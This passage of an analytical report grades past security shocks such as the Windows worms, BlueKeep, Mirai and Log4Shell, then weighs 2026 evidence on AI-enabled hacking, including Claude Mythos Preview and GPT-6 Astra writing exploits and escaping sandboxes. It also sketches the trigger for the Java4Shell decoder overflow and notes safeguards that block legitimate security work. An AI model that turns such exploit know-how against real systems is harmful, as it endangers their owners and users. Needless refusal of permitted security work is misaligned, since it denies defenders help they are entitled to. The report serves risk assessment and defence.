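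None of the original five cases changed a single company as much as the worms changed Microsoft. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates told employees in an email that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) says the Code Red worm of July 2001 gave Microsoft the incentive for this change. According to a history by Scott Shapiro, quoted by Healey, 8,500 employees stopped developing Windows features for two months while security engineers retrained the staff. Microsoft spent $200 million on the program in its first year.

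Microsoft then turned the lessons into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Its paper *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* describes mandatory use and training, and a central security team. Twelve years after the email, Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) credited the program with reducing the flaws in Windows and changing how other companies develop software. The process was still evolving in 2022, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing*. Practice is therefore rated *lasting* and *ecosystem-wide* with high confidence, although some of the evidence is Microsoft's own. Spending is rated *cannot be measured* because a single year's figure shows no trend.

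The program was slow to help. SQL Slammer struck a year after Gates's email, through a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch that many customers had not installed.

### Metasploit and BlueKeep

Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made exploits. Security teams use it to test their own networks, but as with fuzzing, attackers can use it too. Its effect on breaches is almost impossible to isolate, though BlueKeep provides limited evidence.

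BlueKeep, which many people feared would lead to another WannaCry, was a flaw in the remote-access service of older versions of Windows. Microsoft released a patch on May 14, 2019, and Metasploit added an exploit on September 6. The exploit often crashed its target. According to Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019), crashes of the service rose from 10 to 100 a day, starting the day Metasploit added the exploit.

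Some of those crashes presumably came from security teams running tests. Still, a tenfold jump nearly four months after the patch suggests that a convenient tool can matter more than knowledge of the flaw. Attackers made modest use of the tool. One group used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but that group had run a similar campaign before, so BlueKeep gave them an additional way in.

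Microsoft expected worse to follow, and many machines were vulnerable to BlueKeep. The researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by SC Magazine, put the number at more than 724,000 in November 2019. More than a year after the patch, the count was 246,869 (Security Affairs, *246869 Windows systems are still vulnerable to the BlueKeep flaw*). The two counts may use different methods, but either number of machines would have been enough for a large outbreak.

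BlueKeep is rated *none* for breach rates, with moderate confidence, because people would have noticed a worm but might have missed quiet break-ins. It is also rated *none* for practice, with low confidence, because there is no sign that makers or defenders did anything differently afterwards. Spending is rated *cannot be measured*, as are all three outcomes for Metasploit. Companies now routinely use Metasploit to attack their own systems, but there seems to be no record of how many attacked their own systems before it existed.

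### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. At first it got in by trying a list of 62 usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed, rather than by exploiting a software flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used the devices to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The paper counted more than 15,000 such attacks in five months.

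Someone published Mirai's source code on September 30, 2016, and within five months competing operators were running dozens of variants, but Stuxnet's imitators took years to appear. Mirai was easier to copy because it required no test plant or spies, and there were plenty of badly protected devices to practice on.

Mirai's imitators are still active. Cloudflare (2026) attributes 57.23 petabytes of the flood traffic it blocked in August 2026 to Mirai, which is 21% of what it blocked at the network level in the whole quarter. It also gives a share of 46.5%, but it is unclear whether that refers to August or the quarter. Police action early in the year against four of the largest networks of hijacked devices seems to have helped, since the number of very large floods fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, but new variants keep appearing.

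Under the definition of a breach used here, the breach grade is *cannot be measured*, because flooding a website gives the attacker no access to it and many of the hijacked devices belong to households. If hijacked devices counted as breaches, the grade would be *lasting*. Spending is also graded *cannot be measured*.

Practice gets *none*, with low confidence. California and Britain have since outlawed shared default passwords on new devices, but Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that the original method still works largely unchanged on the same kinds of device. Antonakakis and colleagues had pointed out that makers of these devices ignored precautions the computer industry had learned from two decades of worms, so even the reforms that followed the Windows worms had not reached every maker.

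### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free tool that Java programs use to record their activity, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker run code on a server by getting a specially written message into its log. It became public on December 9, 2021, and received the highest possible severity score. Five days later, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

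The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by a body the US government set up to study major incidents. The board was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But it also found that nobody had authoritative figures on exploitation and that many organizations didn't collect them. So the grade for breach rates is *cannot be measured*.

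The response still took a lot of time. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for 16 people, and such efforts delayed other work, including fixes for other flaws. Spending is nonetheless rated *cannot be measured* because nobody has shown whether budgets stayed higher.

The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2022, about 40% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* counts about 40 million vulnerable downloads in 2025, still roughly 13% of the total. Developers haven't become much more careful in general either. In both 2022 and 2023, a safe version was available for 96% of the vulnerable components they downloaded. Practice gets a rating of *none*, with low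 confidence because the downloads show only one kind of behavior.

### The rates with more cases

| Case | Breach rates | Spending | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows worms | Transient, ecosystem-wide | Cannot be measured | Lasting, ecosystem-wide |
| Metasploit | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured |
| BlueKeep | None | Cannot be measured | None |
| Mirai | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | None |
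| Log4Shell | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | None |

With these cases added, six of the nine measurable cases changed practice permanently. The estimated probability that the next case will do so falls from 86% to 64%, as we would expect if choosing famous cases had inflated the first figure. The estimated probability of a lasting, ecosystem-wide change falls less, from 43% to 36%. Spending is still measured in only one case.

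For a lasting rise in breach rates, the answer depends on the cases and on how one treats the missing measurements:

| Cases included | Measured cases only | Unmeasured cases counted as "not lasting" |
|---|---|---|
| Original five | 0 of 1: 33% | 0 of 5: 14% |
| With the five above | 0 of 3: 20% | 0 of 10: 8% |
| With ransomware as well | 1 of 4: 33% | 1 of 11: 15% |
| With Mirai regraded as *lasting* | 2 of 5: 43% | 2 of 11: 23% |

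The right-hand column is the better guide to very large shifts, because the overall records would probably have shown them. For a rise of 10% or 20%, which those records could easily hide, the left-hand column is less misleading, but it is based on five cases at most.

Including ransomware nearly doubles the right-hand estimate. Ransomware clearly gave attackers something new, which is a reason to include it, but it is on the list because it is known to have changed the breach rate. A fair sample would also need gradual changes that made no difference, which are much harder to remember.

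### Other people's lists

Nobody seems to have published a set of past shocks graded on breaches, spending and practice. Johansmeyer's list comes closest, but it shares only WannaCry and NotPetya with the original five cases, and it leaves out Stuxnet, Heartbleed, Spectre, Mirai and Log4Shell. It also isn't limited to attacks, since it includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which a faulty software update caused.

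His answer is more reassuring than the table above. He finds that 82% of the losses fell between 1998 and 2004, and that no event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. Even in 2003, the worst year, losses were $130 billion, compared with $320 billion from natural disasters in 2024. He concludes that societies can absorb such losses and should spend more on recovering quickly.

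Johansmeyer admits that the loss figures are shaky. Many come from popular articles that copy one another. For the Melissa virus of 1999, he chose $1.3 billion over the FBI's estimate of $80 million. Two worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about 41% of the total, and he chose their figures partly by using estimates from Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of scaremongering. The decline doesn't depend on those two worms, because 70% of the remaining losses still occurred before 2005.

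A more basic limit is that he chose events by their losses. Such a list can show how bad the worst events were and whether they became rarer, but not how often an alarming new capability leads to a disaster, because it leaves out the capabilities that caused alarm but no disaster. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), which covers the 100 largest incidents of five years, has the same limit. Reported losses from those incidents total $18 billion, about what Johansmeyer's list gives for WannaCry and NotPetya alone, which shows how far apart reported losses and estimates of total damage can be.

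Healey uses the same worms, and Johansmeyer's figures for them, to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In his view, the worm era ended partly because companies and policymakers pushed Microsoft into an enormous effort, and partly because a security industry developed layered defenses. He expects AI to make vulnerability widespread again before defenders bring it under control. Both agree that the earlier shock faded, but they disagree about whether it would fade again without a comparable effort, and that can't be determined from a list of past losses. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, also uses past worms as its precedent. It describes WannaCry as plausibly among the most costly attacks ever, but ten events on Johansmeyer's list cost more.

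A better reference class would include cases based on the warning, regardless of what happened next. CISA issues emergency directives that order federal agencies to deal with a threat at once, as it did for Log4Shell. Researchers could take every directive and grade each case on the same three outcomes five years later. The sample would include false alarms, though it would still miss gradual changes such as the rise of ransomware.

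## Deciding whether AI belongs with these cases

The best-known attempt to apply this history to AI comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compare AI models with fuzzers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

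1. When large-scale fuzzing began, people worried that it would help attackers find flaws faster, and it did.
2. Fuzzers then became a standard tool of defense, through projects such as OSS-Fuzz.
3. AI models resemble fuzzers in the ways that matter.
4. So AI will "eventually" help defenders more than attackers too, after a transition that may favor attackers.

Carlini and colleagues' claim that early fuzzing helped attackers is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. They give no figures for how much it helped, and hardly any exist. Even in the best-documented case, the Android flaw that syzbot had reported publicly, nobody has shown that the attackers learned of it from the report.

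The evidence that fuzzing became a standard defense is much better, since OSS-Fuzz alone has covered well over a thousand projects. But it reached that coverage because Google paid for the machines, and a lot of software still goes unfuzzed. Nobody can show that fuzzing reduced breaches, which is what an insurer would want to know.

The conclusion that AI will eventually help defenders also has no timeframe, so it is compatible with almost anything happening in the next five years. The earlier transition doesn't provide a clear timeframe either, because its length depends on where one starts counting. Google's service started three years after the free fuzzer AFL and 28 years after Miller's first experiments.

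That leaves the resemblance between AI and fuzzers, on which the whole argument depends.

### Writing exploits as well as finding flaws

When a fuzzer crashes a program, someone with rare skills still has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash and, if so, write an exploit. Mythos Preview can do this work too. In one test on flaws in Firefox, it produced working exploits 181 times, while the preceding model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps code on a web page away from the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits could have taken over a user's machine by itself. In a separate case, however, the model combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

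It also did well on software that fuzzers had already searched. When Carlini and colleagues ran it on about a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, it took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took over none.

Some of this work used to require years of training. Anthropic engineers with no security background asked Mythos Preview overnight to find a way of running code on other people's machines, and had a complete exploit by morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, though. Given a public description of a known Linux flaw and the code that fixed it, the model could write an exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say this has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks.

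In this respect AI is closer to Metasploit than to a fuzzer. Attacks using the BlueKeep flaw seem to have jumped once Metasploit offered an exploit for it. But people wrote Metasploit's exploits one at a time, whereas a model can write them on request. Nobody could measure Metasploit's effect on breach rates, so the comparison isn't grounds for predicting disaster, but it does remove much of the reassurance that fuzzing seemed to offer.

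### How big the leap was

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models being seen as powerful, and many people in security suspected it of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without catastrophe.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces part of this dispute to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much better. Several of the tests were also too easy to show the difference. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which involved writing exploits, and estimated that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

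Epoch AI was less sure about a leap in finding flaws. Among 21 well-known organizations, published serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, says even small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it.

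The least favorable result for Anthropic came from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools the project had used before.

This weakens the comparison with fuzzers, which find flaws but don't write exploits. The leap is well established in exploit writing but doubtful in finding flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the model's overall abilities as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

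Later models make the sceptical case about exploits harder to defend. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws in the ExploitGym test, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives its ExploitGym result, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, adds a result from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own test of complete simulated attacks.

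| Model | Month in 2026 | ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 17.5% | 29.2% | Cheng and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Mythos 5 | June | – | 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 42.4% | 59% | Android Central; Irregular |

Both scores at least doubled in five months, although the companies may not have run ExploitGym under identical conditions. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI they estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so 42.4% is about two-thirds of the maximum possible score.

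OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware showed more modest abilities. The model found and exploited several zero-days, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

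Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe smaller steps after April. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview at skills like exploit writing, and found in September that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5. More surprisingly, a July card reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A model can evidently get better at finding flaws without becoming equally good at exploiting them, so a company could in principle offer the public a model that is more useful for fixing software than for attacking it.

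### No single shock to absorb

Carlini and colleagues see no reason to expect progress to level off at Mythos Preview, and so far it hasn't. This matters for the grades because the earlier trend is a large part of the threat from AI.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in April. If so, the leap gave defenders 7 months less to prepare for a capability that models improving at the old rate would have reached in about November anyway.

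Suppose each new generation of models exposes flaws that the last one missed, and organizations take a year to deal with them. If a new generation arrives every six months, each wave of breaches starts before the previous one has ended. Each wave would be *transient* on its own, but the breach rate would stay above its old trend for as long as the waves kept coming, so it would appear in the record as a *lasting* shift.

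The waves will shrink if well-kept software runs out of findable flaws. The curl result suggests this can happen, since earlier AI tools seem to have left Mythos Preview very little to find. OpenSSL suggests otherwise, since its count of published vulnerabilities has surged this year despite a decade of fuzzing. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by taking fifty programs, fixing everything that one model finds in them, and then running each new model on the same code with the same budget. If the number of flaws found fell from one generation to the next, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's "eventually", at least for old code.

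### Three theories of who gains

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of zero-days the attackers end up with is

A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, about 9 of the attackers' 10 are unknown to the defenders. If each side finds 50, 25 of the attackers' flaws are unknown to the defenders, the worst point for defenders. If each side finds 90, the number falls back to 9. Growing investment therefore favors attackers at first and defenders later. This pattern supports Anthropic's forecast of a bad transition followed by a better equilibrium, and doesn't rely on the history of fuzzing.

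The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws. Böhme and Falk's result that finding more bugs takes exponentially more effort conflicts with the second assumption, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the basic pattern holds even with diminishing returns. Defenders do better than the formula suggests if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may well happen if they use the same AI tools. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term impact of automation ambiguous. They think it favors defense in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

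The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but an organization that never installs patches is exposed to every flaw the attackers find, whether or not the defenders found it too:

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Usable against an organization that patches at once | Usable against one that never patches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 |
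| 100 | 0 | 100 |

When investment is low, an organization that patches at once is almost as exposed as one that doesn't, because attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw. As tools improve, the first eventually becomes safe, while the second becomes steadily less safe. Real organizations fall somewhere in between, but the gap between fast and slow patchers should widen.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, also identifies installing patches as the bottleneck. Testing patches faster would help more than writing them faster, because organizations delay partly for fear of breaking something. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and asked how AI would change each. He assumes that the effect depends on how capable AI becomes and who can get it, and he predicts no overall winner. AI should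 help defenders with tedious work such as reviewing old code and checking settings, especially in small organizations that can't hire specialists. Defenders can also run large models openly on their own networks, while an intruder's software has to stay small or hide its traffic. But AI will also give defenders more code to protect, and Lohn warns that they may struggle to keep up if it speeds up the discovery of flaws that are hard to patch.

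Lohn calls his assessments preliminary. A list of 44 possible effects is most useful for deciding what to measure, and is not enough on its own to support a forecast. The time it takes to install a patch looks like a better measure than the number of flaws found.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make the most definite prediction of the three, that attacks on "trailing-edge organizations" will increase dramatically in the near future. These organizations run old software, have few security staff and spend more only after an attack. A UK government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone assume that such firms will go on reacting late, and that the cost of the skilled labor an attack requires has protected them so far. AI weakens that protection by reducing the cost.

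Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer has a 5% chance of earning a gang $100,000, for an expected income of $5,000. If the attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled work, the gang would expect to lose money, but if AI cuts the cost to $1,000, every similar firm becomes a profitable target. Ransomware appears to have raised the number of incidents in much the same way.

This account has some problems. Murphy and Stone say damaging attacks were scarce before AI, but the Cyentia Institute found that the annual risk for firms with under $1 billion in revenue had more than doubled by 2024. The protection Murphy and Stone describe was already weakening. AI also doesn't make victims more willing to pay, and the share of ransomware victims who pay has been falling. If the chance of payment in the example dropped from 5% to below 1%, the attack would lose money even at the lower cost. Some slow firms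 will also benefit because cloud providers and makers of self-updating software can fix flaws without the customer doing anything. Murphy and Stone acknowledge this, but they expect old and custom-built systems to miss out.

The assumption about late reactions seems safe, though. An audit listed weaknesses in Equifax's patching, and two years later the company still had not fixed several of them when attackers took the records of about 148 million Americans. AI can find a forgotten server, but a company still has to set up the AI tool and act on the result.

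### Where the five cases apply

The five cases are similar enough to AI to help forecast how makers and defenders will respond, but they are a poor basis for forecasting breach rates. Only EternalBlue's grade on breach rates is measured, and EternalBlue faded partly because it was one exploit for one flaw. The cases are more useful taken separately, because each resembles AI in a way the others don't.

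Stuxnet was hard to imitate because people who could study its code still lacked the test centrifuges and the spies. AI makes exploits easier to produce but supplies neither of those, so custom-built sabotage of a particular plant should remain difficult. Attacks on ordinary office networks are easier to prepare, because an attacker can install the same software as the victim and practice on it. The slow arrival of Stuxnet's successors is therefore no reason to expect a similar delay in attacks on these networks. Mirai, which others copied within months, is probably the better precedent for them.

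Heartbleed provides the best evidence on the speed of patching. Popular websites fixed most of the problem in two weeks, and then progress almost stopped. The long tail of unpatched machines should carry over to AI because, as Murphy and Stone point out, some of those devices' makers have gone out of business. The quick start may not carry over, because in 2014 everyone was working on the same flaw, whereas Carlini and colleagues said in April that they had thousands of serious vulnerabilities to report and that makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of their finds. Heartbleed doesn't show how much longer than two weeks patching would take if a hundred urgent patches arrived together.

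Many organizations still had not installed the fix for EternalBlue when WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released it. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview might need less than a day to turn a patch into an exploit, which would leave the same organizations far less time. We can't infer from EternalBlue how often this will happen. An exploit of that quality used to require an intelligence agency and a leak. If models can produce similar ones on request, the nine years without another NotPetya will be even weaker evidence about the future than they already were, although criminals will still have little use for an uncontrolled worm.

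Spectre and Meltdown are the closest match for the hard-to-patch flaws that worry Lohn. Makers accepted slower computers to protect against attacks that nobody had seen, which suggests that they will accept defenses with serious drawbacks when the danger is clear enough. Attackers are not known to have used a ready-made exploit, probably because they had easier methods. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because attackers will have less reason to ignore difficult attacks if models make them easier. But the easy attacks will get easier too, and it's unclear which effect will be larger.

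Fuzzing is the best precedent for tools that both sides share, and its main lesson is that somebody has to pay for defenders who can't afford the tools. But access to the strongest AI models has been more restricted. Anyone could download the fuzzer AFL from the day it came out, whereas only about 200 organizations had Mythos-level models before June 2026, according to SC Media. Fable, the public version that followed, blocks most cybersecurity requests or passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic (2026) now offers security teams three levels of access, and OpenAI has also restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest functions.

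Such a head start could help defenders a lot, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. If defenders with the new tools find 90 flaws out of 100 while attackers with the old ones find 10, the attackers are left with an average of one zero-day. With equal tools, they would have between 9 and 25 over most of the transition. The restrictions could also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake. The restrictions may also not last long. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. An organization that installs a patch after that will be too late to benefit from the head start.

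## Scoring AI-enabled offense on the same measures

The most useful starting date for grading AI is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although models had already been getting better at hacking for at least a year. A shift counts as *lasting* only if it is visible five years after the event, so AI can't receive that grade before April 2031. Until then, the evidence can only show whether an outcome has departed from its earlier trend.

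People who warn about AI often mix up four quantities: disclosed flaws, exploited flaws, attacks and breaches. One exploited flaw can lead to millions of attacks, and most or all of them may fail. The score depends on breaches, for which the 2026 data is most limited.

### Disclosed flaws have doubled

Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, by the count in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, sets this beside an official figure from CISA, more than 67,000 new CVEs by late September. The total passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the figure for 2025, according to a report in The Register cited by Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

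The count was already growing before AI became good at this work. CISA says that yearly submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, still close to that trend. The 2025 total must have been below 50,000, so 29% growth would have put the 2026 total below 65,000. The actual total was already far above that with seven weeks of the year left.

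The timing makes AI the most likely cause of the increase. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published an average of about 100 flaws a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. AI's role in finding individual flaws is harder to prove, because researchers don't have to say which tools they used. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, a small fraction of the total.

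Even 100,000 understates what AI has found. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but only 126 had become published CVEs by VulnCheck's July count. Attackers rarely report the flaws they find, so the disclosure count mostly reflects how hard researchers and makers are searching and is a poor measure of offense.

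### Exploited flaws have risen less

Four organizations have published counts of exploited flaws, and the counts look inconsistent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the count from the security company Rapid7.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | What the count includes |
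|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–August | 141 | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in that period |
| CISA | January–September | 249 | Flaws of any age added to its public catalog |
| VulnCheck | January–June | Nearly 500 | Flaws of any age added to its own catalog |
| Rapid7 | July–September | 43 | Newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity |

The differences come mostly from these rules, and CISA and VulnCheck also each decide what to list. Comparing totals across organizations is therefore meaningless, but each organization's total can be compared with its own earlier totals.

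Google's count of 141 in eight months compares with 127 in all of 2025, a 67% rise in the monthly rate. Additions to CISA's catalog grew more slowly, rising 37% on the year before, while CVEs rose 105%, according to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), published by Cisco's research group Talos.

Rosendahl points out that additions to the catalog had already grown by 30% in 2025. The 37% growth in 2026 put them only about 5% above what another year of 30% growth would have produced. By the same comparison, disclosures in 2026 were about 59% above their trend. One earlier year is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that most of the rise in exploited flaws would have happened anyway.

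Google's larger increase may mean that attackers are moving towards recently disclosed flaws, since its count excludes the older ones that make up a third of CISA's. Google attributes the rise to n-days rather than zero-days, and suspects that attackers are using AI to work out what patches fix. One of its examples is a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

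VulnCheck's data support this only in part. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, which fits Google's point about n-days. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year, which is hard to reconcile with Google's 67% rise. Google's count runs two months longer, so the increase may have come mostly in the summer.

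All these companies sell security products, as does Google, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. Most of them are playing it down, but that can serve their commercial interests too. If attackers use only a few of 100,000 flaws, customers need somebody to tell them which few, and VulnCheck and Rapid7 sell that information. CISA's catalog is the safer guide to the trend because CISA has nothing to sell, although its count also depends on how much evidence reaches it.

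### What the 1% figure means

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Some of the attributions come from an academic project at Berkeley, and the rest come from VulnCheck's tracking of Glasswing.

With only 14 cases, the data are consistent with a true rate of about 0.7% to 2.2%. The observed rate will probably rise, because many of these flaws were new when VulnCheck counted them and exploitation often takes months. For Glasswing, the count was one exploited flaw out of 126.

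More importantly, the figure covers only flaws that researchers found with AI, so it leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws found without it. The 1.3% is good evidence that AI-found flaws are no more attractive to attackers than others, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers.

### The PHP flaws of October

The hardest test so far involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found bugs in PHP in 2024 that looked worrying but impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits. The pair of flaws it exploited, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without a password. OpenAI, which helped with the discovery, called it "one of the most impactful security issues in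 recent memory" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Black October*).

Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, gives the timeline:

- In August, Calif and the cloud security firm Wiz found the flaws. PHP's maintainers then spent weeks getting fixes to the largest web hosts in secret.
- On October 17, somebody tried to exploit the flaws against a decoy machine run by Amazon. Nobody knows how the attacker had learned of them.
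- On October 20, a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some details. French public bodies and the Dutch cybersecurity agency, among others, took websites offline.
- On October 21, the public patches came out. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before, hundreds of thousands within two hours after, and then millions.

Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell a very large number of times, but very few breaches are known. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no publicly known victim as of October 26. Decoys run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending actual code. Adel Karimi, who works for the AI search company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful takeovers of his decoys, but he had deliberately made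 them easy to attack.

CISA added both flaws to its catalog that day, confirming that attackers were using them. But attempts against decoys are enough for a flaw to be listed, and Alspach (2026) noted in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

There are two reports of real victims. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government. That report may well be right, and 24 compromised firewalls could matter a great deal if they protect important networks.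 But this is far short of the mass hacking of websites that many people expected. Whittaker, who had also expected it, wrote two days later that it had largely been averted.

He credits the secret distribution of patches, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The effects of the two are difficult to separate. The luck may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive says works on ordinary server configurations. PHP's maintainers issued fixes only for version 8.2 and later, so older installations have no official patch. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a follow-up flaw reopened the same line of attack in November.

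Some breaches may also be undiscovered. A security consultant quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) says that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. There is already good evidence that no worm or other obvious outbreak followed, but a quiet theft campaign could still come to light in 2027.

### The Java flaw of November

*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a flaw in Java that its finders named Java4Shell. Java programs often decode Base64, a way of writing data as plain text. To do this faster on certain Intel and AMD chips, Java used hand-written processor instructions that contained a mistake. Given 64 letter As followed by an equals sign, the decoder wrote 64 bytes into a space that might hold only 50, overwriting whatever came next. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who carefully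 arranges the neighboring memory can take over the server.

A Calif researcher found the Java bug Java4Shell in about an hour with OpenAI's Codex. The first working exploit took two more hours, and the computing cost less than $200 in total, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a patch on November 17.

Two days later, people were trying to exploit it, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation on November 30, and described the flaw as much harder to exploit in practice than in theory. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to understate the danger.

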